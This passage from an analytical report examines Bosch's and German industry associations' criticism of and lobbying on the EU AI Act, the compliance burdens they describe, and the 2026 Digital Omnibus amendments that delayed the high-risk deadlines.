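
### Compliance costs and investment

Much of the evidence on costs comes from groups with an interest in the outcome. KIBV (2026), the German AI industry association, quotes a mid-sized industrial AI company that spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without making its product better. A small legal technology firm told the association that it could not properly study about a thousand pages of regulatory material. KIBV chose these cases to support its lobbying, though it calls them representative.

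KIBV also cites a Commission forecast that the proposed reforms would save up to 1 billion euros a year in administrative costs, or about 5 billion by 2029. This forecast is more useful because it comes from the body that proposed the Act, but it covers only the paperwork that the reforms would remove. Meyers expects the real burden to come from the Act's substantive demands on AI firms.

Siemens has made the most specific threat about investment. It has set aside about 1 billion euros for industrial AI and expects to spend a substantial part outside Europe. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, says regulation is the decisive reason, according to Techzine's *Siemens warns EU regulations are slowing down AI investments*. A company of that size would not say this lightly to its shareholders. But Siemens also has customers and factories abroad, and Busch didn't say how much it would have spent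 in Europe under different rules.

*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews, found that companies had more trouble with overlaps between the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on machinery, medical devices and financial services, than with the Act itself. Interviews cannot measure how much these overlaps cost, but the finding supports a narrower version of Hartung's complaint. A manufacturer like Bosch has to comply with several of these laws at once, which can mean proving much the same thing twice even if each law is reasonable.

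There appears to be no reliable estimate of how much AI investment Europe has lost because of the Act. The evidence supports Hartung's claims that the rules create uncertainty and duplicated work, but gives little support to his larger claim that they are making Europe fall behind.

### Harsher critics and the Act's defenders

Weeks after Hartung's speech, Busch and Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, went further in a joint newspaper interview. Busch called the Act "one of the key reasons why Europe is falling behind", according to Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation*. He also called the EU's Data Act, a separate law on the use of company and consumer data, "toxic" for digital business models. He refused to support an open letter in which Alphabet, Meta and other companies asked for a delay, because it would leave the Act's basic faults in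 place. A delay would have addressed more of Hartung's concerns than Busch's, since Hartung had called the EU's approach correct and complained mostly about how it was being implemented.

Klein and Busch both denied that a shortage of computing infrastructure was Europe's main problem, and wanted easier access to data instead. Their argument weakens the explanation based on computing power, at least for industrial AI, which can often use existing models, but it is less persuasive for companies that train the largest models from scratch.

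In spring 2026 Busch added that the EU wrongly treated industrial AI like consumer AI, and machine data like personal data. He has a point about duplication where machinery law already covers a risk. But an industrial robot can injure a worker, so factory AI is not low-risk just because no consumer uses it.

In April 2026, Germany's TÜV Association, which represents technical inspection companies, called for swift implementation of the Act. Kloepfel Consulting's *Implement AI Act swiftly* (2026) reports that the association wanted a uniform framework for industrial AI across Europe and warned that AI also creates new risks in factories. The association's members earn money from testing products, so they have an interest in strict rules, just as manufacturers have an interest in lighter ones.

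Support for the Act from within the car industry is more telling. Corina Apachiţe works for Aumovio, a rival supplier that used to be Continental's automotive business. In an interview published by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German AI network, she said the Act had created a clear framework for using AI.

Meyers defends the Act's design while criticising parts of it. Providers of high-risk systems have to reduce risks only to an acceptable level, and they may choose how to comply. This flexibility also makes the law harder to predict, particularly because the Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list after a company has invested. He therefore wants authorities to apply the Act proportionately and consistently, and to be cautious about extending it.

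### Bosch's investments, patents and partners

Bosch had a large financial interest in the rules Hartung criticised. It planned to invest more than 2.5 billion euros in AI by the end of 2027. It expected its sales of software, sensors, high-performance computers and network components for assisted and automated driving to double to well over 10 billion euros by the mid-2030s. WardsAuto wrongly gives the date as 2030 and the sum as software sales alone.

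Lighter rules would make these plans cheaper, which is a reason to treat Hartung's claims with some caution. But strict regulation might also help Bosch by protecting it from smaller competitors, because a group with its own head of IT law can cope with complicated rules more easily than a start-up can. Hartung announced 2.5 billion euros of investment in the same speech, which showed that the Act had not put Bosch off AI, although he did not say how much of the money Bosch would spend in Europe.

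Hartung also said that no company had registered more AI patents with the European Patent Office since 2013 than Bosch. In the summary of its press release, Bosch likewise claims to lead Europe, but in the body it calls itself only "one of the leading applicants", with more than 1,500 applications in five years. Wissenbach and colleagues wrote that Bosch holds "most of the AI patents in Europe". If "most" means more than half, neither the speech nor the press release supports this. Applications are also easier to accumulate than granted patents.

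Hartung's warning about dependence on others also applies to Bosch's own choices. Bosch's venture capital arm co-led a 2023 investment round in Aleph Alpha, a German AI start-up, but for factory AI Bosch chose an American partner, Microsoft. Chambers (2026) reported in *Bosch and Microsoft team up to advance agentic AI in factories* that the two companies presented their joint work at the CES technology fair in January 2026. By October they had expanded it at Bosch's Stuttgart-Feuerbach plant, where a digital agent analyses production data for shift supervisors and saves them up to eight hours a week. The Munich Eye's *Bosch partners with Microsoft to drive AI integration amid dependency concerns* reports that experts warned of German industry relying too heavily on American technology firms.

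The article gives no contract terms, so it is unclear how easily Bosch could change supplier. Hartung could have cited the partnership as proof that Europe lacks strong AI providers. The partnership also shows that European manufacturers can deepen their dependence on foreign providers through what they buy, however the EU regulates AI.

### Later statements by Bosch's leaders

Rueckert was milder than Hartung in her part of the June 2025 speech, where she hoped for "clever, practical, and worry-free rules". At the Hannover industrial fair in 2026, she called AI the "decisive lever" for the future of German and European industry and said the main question was how quickly companies would use it. Bosch's press release with her remarks, *Hannover Messe 2026* (2026), contains no complaint about regulation.

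In June 2026, in one of his last public statements as chief executive, Hartung spoke about demand for humanoid robot parts, according to Bosch's *BCW 2026* (2026). His successor, Fischer, appears to have said nothing in public about the AI Act. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Bosch-Chef Christian Fischer* reports that he said in November 2026 that "we" must break the shackles put on ourselves over the years, but he was talking about reorganising Bosch.

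## What Bosch and its trade associations asked lawmakers to change

There is little public record of what Bosch itself asked for in the AI Act. Its trade associations published long, detailed lists of demands, but they also represent many other companies, so their papers cannot show what Bosch wanted.

### Bosch's own requests

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose tasks included drafting ethics guidelines. Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) lists Bosch among the companies they came from. Bosch's member was Christoph Peylo, according to his IAPP biography. Some members later left and others replaced them. In *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022), the EU commissioner for the internal market gave the final membership as 50, with 23 from industry, 17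 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. Peylo's membership does not show which of the group's ideas, if any, came from Bosch.

Bosch's clearest request in its own name is still its call, in the German lobbying register, for "trust-building", risk-based regulation. Bosch filed the entry on 25 June 2024, after lawmakers had finished the Act, which is dated 13 June 2024. Its entries on many other laws have neighbouring reference numbers, so Bosch probably filed them as a batch, and the filing date is weak evidence of when its lobbying began. Two years later, the entry still described the Act as a proposal.

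The entry names no article that Bosch wanted to change, and most supporters of the Act could agree with what it says. Bosch was more specific about other laws. Its full register entry, Lobbyregister's *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2022), last updated in July 2026, lists 31 legislative subjects. Bosch attached four papers that it had sent to the government on sustainability reporting, one of them eleven pages long, but none on the AI Act.

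Bosch reported spending between 1.73 and 1.74 million euros on lobbying in 2025, with staff time equal to 5.9 full-time posts. It named 34 people who lobby for it, including Christian Fischer and Tanja Rueckert. These figures cover all subjects, from hydrogen taxes to battery rules, and the share for AI is unknown. They include only lobbying of the German parliament and government, although lawmakers negotiated the AI Act in Brussels.

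Bosch has commented on AI policy under its own name at least once. Six days before Bosch published its code of ethics, one of its employees wrote to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. In the letter, *Intellectual Property Policy and Artificial Intelligence*, Grzesik (2020) called the agency's list of questions fairly complete but complained that discussions among people who are not AI experts sometimes lack focus. The letter was about intellectual property and is not relevant to the AI Act.

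It is unclear whether Bosch also sent the European Commission its own comments on the 2020 White Paper, which set out early ideas for the law, or on the 2021 proposal. It is also unconfirmed whether Bosch signed the open letters of June 2023 and July 2025, in which European companies criticised the Act, or joined the AI Pact, the Commission's voluntary scheme in which companies promise to meet the Act's main duties early. Unlike joining the Pact, signing either letter would be evidence of what Bosch wanted changed.

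### What the associations wanted before 2024

Bosch belongs to ZVEI, the German electrical and digital industry association; the VDA, which represents carmakers and suppliers and has more than 650 members; and the digital association Bitkom. Peylo sits on Bitkom's AI advisory board, which gave Bosch a way to influence that association's views, but no available document shows that he shaped its position on the Act.

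All three associations supported rules based on risk and wanted a narrower definition of AI. The 2021 proposal covered software built with any technique on a list that included statistical methods and rules written by people. ZVEI (2021) objected that the list covered software that industry had used for decades. One example was the programmable logic controller, a simple industrial computer that might stop a press when somebody reaches into it. Bitkom's *The AI Act* (2022) named two fundamental concerns, the definition and the high-risk category. By the final negotiations, Bitkom wanted the law to concentrate on methods that learn from data (*The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

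Lawmakers granted part of this request. The 2024 text has no list of techniques and instead defines AI by whether a system infers how to produce its output. Its introductory recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the controller on the press should be exempt. But they still include some systems that reason from encoded knowledge without learning from data, which Bitkom's approach would have left out.

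The associations had less success changing the definition of "safety component", which determines whether much of the AI in industrial products is high-risk. The 2021 definition included components whose failure endangers property. ZVEI wanted to limit it to dangers to people, because otherwise AI that only predicts when a machine will need repair could count as a safety component. VDA's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a position paper from July 2023, welcomed the European Parliament's decision to delete "property", but the final text kept the word.

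The VDA also wanted the definition to cover only failures that endanger people directly. In its example, a voice assistant talks nonsense, and the driver argues with it, loses concentration and steers into oncoming traffic. The VDA argued that the assistant is not a safety component because the accident depends on the driver's reaction. Lawmakers did not adopt this distinction. They had reason to be careful with it, since many safety systems work through human reactions. For example, a warning that fails to sound causes an accident only because the driver does not brake.

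On vehicles, the VDA mainly asked lawmakers to keep the Commission's 2021 proposal to leave the detailed rules to type approval. The 2024 text kept this arrangement, which was not a concession won by the car industry, since the Commission had already proposed it. The VDA also suggested that the industry itself could decide which vehicle components are high-risk. Lawmakers refused and applied the Act's general classification rule to vehicles.

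The VDA also warned that requiring human oversight could stop an emergency brake from working as intended. The 2024 text largely removed this problem by keeping the requirement proportionate and not applying it directly to vehicles.

The associations' smaller demands had mixed results:

| Demand | Earlier draft | 2024 text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZVEI: stop requiring data that is "free of errors and complete" | An absolute requirement | Required "to the best extent possible" | Largely granted |
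| ZVEI: limit risk management to health, safety and fundamental rights | All known and foreseeable risks | Limited to these three | Granted |
| Bitkom: count a listed use as high-risk only if it could do significant harm | Every listed use was high-risk | Exemptions for systems without significant risk, but never for profiling people | Largely granted |
| Bitkom: no compulsory notice to an authority, with up to three months for its reply, before using that exemption | Parliament's 2023 version required it | Providers document their reasons and register the system | Granted |
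| VDA: turn detailed data rules into recommendations | Binding | Binding | Refused |
| ZVEI: no duties for organisations that only use AI | Duties for users | Duties for deployers | Refused |

Governments, other companies and members of Parliament wanted some of the same changes as the associations, so a match between an association's demand and the final text does not prove that the association caused the change. There is even less reason to credit Bosch, because its part in these papers is unknown.

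The VDA also endorsed the EU's approach in 2023 and asked negotiators to finish quickly so that companies would have legal certainty, although the law later drew criticism from industry.

### ZVEI's proposals of June 2025

ZVEI published *Verschlankung des AI Acts* ("Slimming down the AI Act") on 19 June 2025, five days before Hartung's speech. The paper makes the same complaint about late standards, but its proposals are much more precise than his.

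ZVEI wanted the AI Act to exempt all products covered by the safety laws in Section A of its Annex I, such as machinery, radio equipment and medical devices. Any extra rules for AI would go into those laws instead. As a fallback, ZVEI proposed moving the products to Section B, where vehicles already were. It pointed out that the AI Act and the EU's machinery law define "safety component" differently, so a part could be a safety component under one law but not the other. Medical devices had a similar problem, because the AI Act and the medical device law both require a risk management system, and manufacturers have to work out where the requirements differ.

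ZVEI's proposal goes further than anything Bosch is known to have requested. It would have replaced many of the uniform EU rules, which Hartung endorsed, with separate rules for each type of product. Bosch may have supported the proposal privately, but its membership of ZVEI is not enough to show that.

ZVEI also asked the EU to give companies 24 months to comply, counted from the publication of the harmonised standards. If lawmakers refused, it wanted manufacturers to be allowed to assess their own products until the standards were ready. Otherwise, it argued, companies without standards to follow would all need outside assessors at the same time.

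ZVEI also asked for changes affecting large language models, because it feared that a manufacturer that adapts someone else's model could unexpectedly become responsible for the model itself. This matters to Bosch, which prefers to use its partners' models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines removed most of this risk. Under them, a company generally counts as the provider of an adapted model only if the adaptation used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

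ZVEI supported its case with a survey of its members, in which 65 percent did not yet know how they would implement the Act and only 30 percent said it increased legal certainty. Both results fit Hartung's complaint about confusion. In the same survey, 85 percent thought the Act did not make them more competitive, but this is weaker evidence because few safety laws are meant to increase competitiveness. ZVEI also cited a Commission study that estimated that assessing one AI product could cost 300,000 euros or more, which would be a much heavier burden for a small manufacturer than for Bosch.

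### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026. The member states followed on 29 June, and the package took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Lawmakers had given the new deadlines "utmost priority" because those duties were about to begin, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

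The dates now in force are:

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Section A | AI that cuts off the gas in a boiler | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI that stops a robot when a person comes close | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
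| AI in vehicles | Emergency braking | No date, left to vehicle law | No date, left to vehicle law |

This only partly meets Hartung's complaint about late standards. ZVEI had asked for 24 months after publication, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. If the standards bodies finish at the end of 2026, as they plan, companies will have about eleven months to prepare listed systems and nineteen months to prepare products. The Commission's check of the standards will shorten both periods. Lawmakers also refused to let manufacturers assess their own products without standards where product law would otherwise require an outside assessor. But they made assessors easier to find by letting bodies that already test products under existing safety laws also assess the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies have until January 2028 to apply for separate approval under the AI Act.

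#### Machinery and other industrial products

Lawmakers accepted ZVEI's fallback proposal only for machinery, which they moved to Section B, so manufacturers of industrial robots will deal mainly with machinery law. The underlying duties remain, because the Commission must write rules into machinery law that reflect the Act's technical requirements and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. This is stricter than the arrangement for vehicles, which covers only the technical requirements.

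The change should reduce duplicated paperwork for Bosch, which supplies factory equipment. Manufacturers will still need to test and document a robot's AI, but they can demonstrate its safety under one law. How much Bosch saves depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

Gas appliances, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices stay in Section A. By August 2027 the Commission must identify cases in which these products' own safety laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may waive the matching AI Act duties in those cases. A boiler maker could benefit if gas appliance law already contains an equivalent test, but has to plan for both laws until the Commission decides.

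#### A clearer definition of "safety component"

The amended Act states that AI used only for convenience, user assistance, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component, as long as it does not deal with safety. This addresses much of ZVEI's 2021 concern that the law would treat quality control and predictive maintenance as high-risk, although the definition still includes the word "property". AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, regardless of how its maker describes it.

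Under the new text, an AI in Bosch's breakdown service for lifts is now clearly not a safety component if it only tells callers when a technician will arrive. If the same AI has to recognise that a trapped passenger is having a heart attack and pass the call to a person, its failure could endanger a life, and Bosch would probably have to treat it as a safety component. The VDA's voice assistant remains harder to classify because the new text still does not distinguish between direct and indirect danger.

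ZVEI's clearest success concerned radio equipment. In 2021 it argued that an outside check on a product's use of radio frequencies should not make the product high-risk, because such checks have nothing to do with injuries. The 2024 text did not include this change, but the 2026 amendment does, so a connected oven can no longer be classed as high-risk merely because an outside body checks its wireless module.

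#### The complaints that remain

The amendment leaves the definition of an AI system unchanged, so the main complaint of Philipp Haas, Bosch's head of IT law, still applies. In 2025 ZVEI raised the related problem that programs using mathematical optimisation, for instance to plan the cheapest route for a delivery van, also infer a result, although the Commission's guidelines were supposed to exempt some of them. The amendment also keeps the wording of the "no significant risk" exemption, which Haas criticised too.

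Hartung's objection to continuous testing, monitoring and documentation has had little effect on those duties. Smaller companies may use simplified documentation, but Bosch is far too large to qualify. The Act now calls for companies to support their employees' understanding of AI instead of ensuring that it is sufficient. Bosch gains little from this change because it has already trained tens of thousands of people.

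The future vehicle rules are also still undecided, but the amendment lets member states permit tests of high-risk vehicle AI in real conditions once they have set out safeguards for the tests. If governments use this option, it will meet the VDA's 2023 request for easier testing of prototypes on public roads.

### The case against the delay

Consumer and civil-rights groups have good reason to object to the new dates. A job applicant rejected by recruitment software in 2027 may not benefit from the Act's rules on biased data and human oversight, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. Data protection and equality law still apply, but the applicant may find it hard to prove discrimination without the records the AI Act requires.

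The treatment of older products strengthens this objection. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Bosch could launch a boiler with AI safety controls in July 2028 and sell it unchanged for years, while a competitor that launched a similar boiler in September would have to comply fully. The original Act already had a grace period, but the later dates allow more products to use it and give manufacturers a reason to put off improvements that would count as a significant change.

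Supporters of the delay can answer that the duties protect people poorly without standards or working authorities. A company could have spent heavily on documents in 2026 and still not known whether its system was safe enough, and some countries might have had no authority ready to check. That justifies postponing the deadlines, but it is a weaker argument for exempting unchanged models indefinitely, because manufacturers could reasonably be given a few years to make those models comply once the standards exist.
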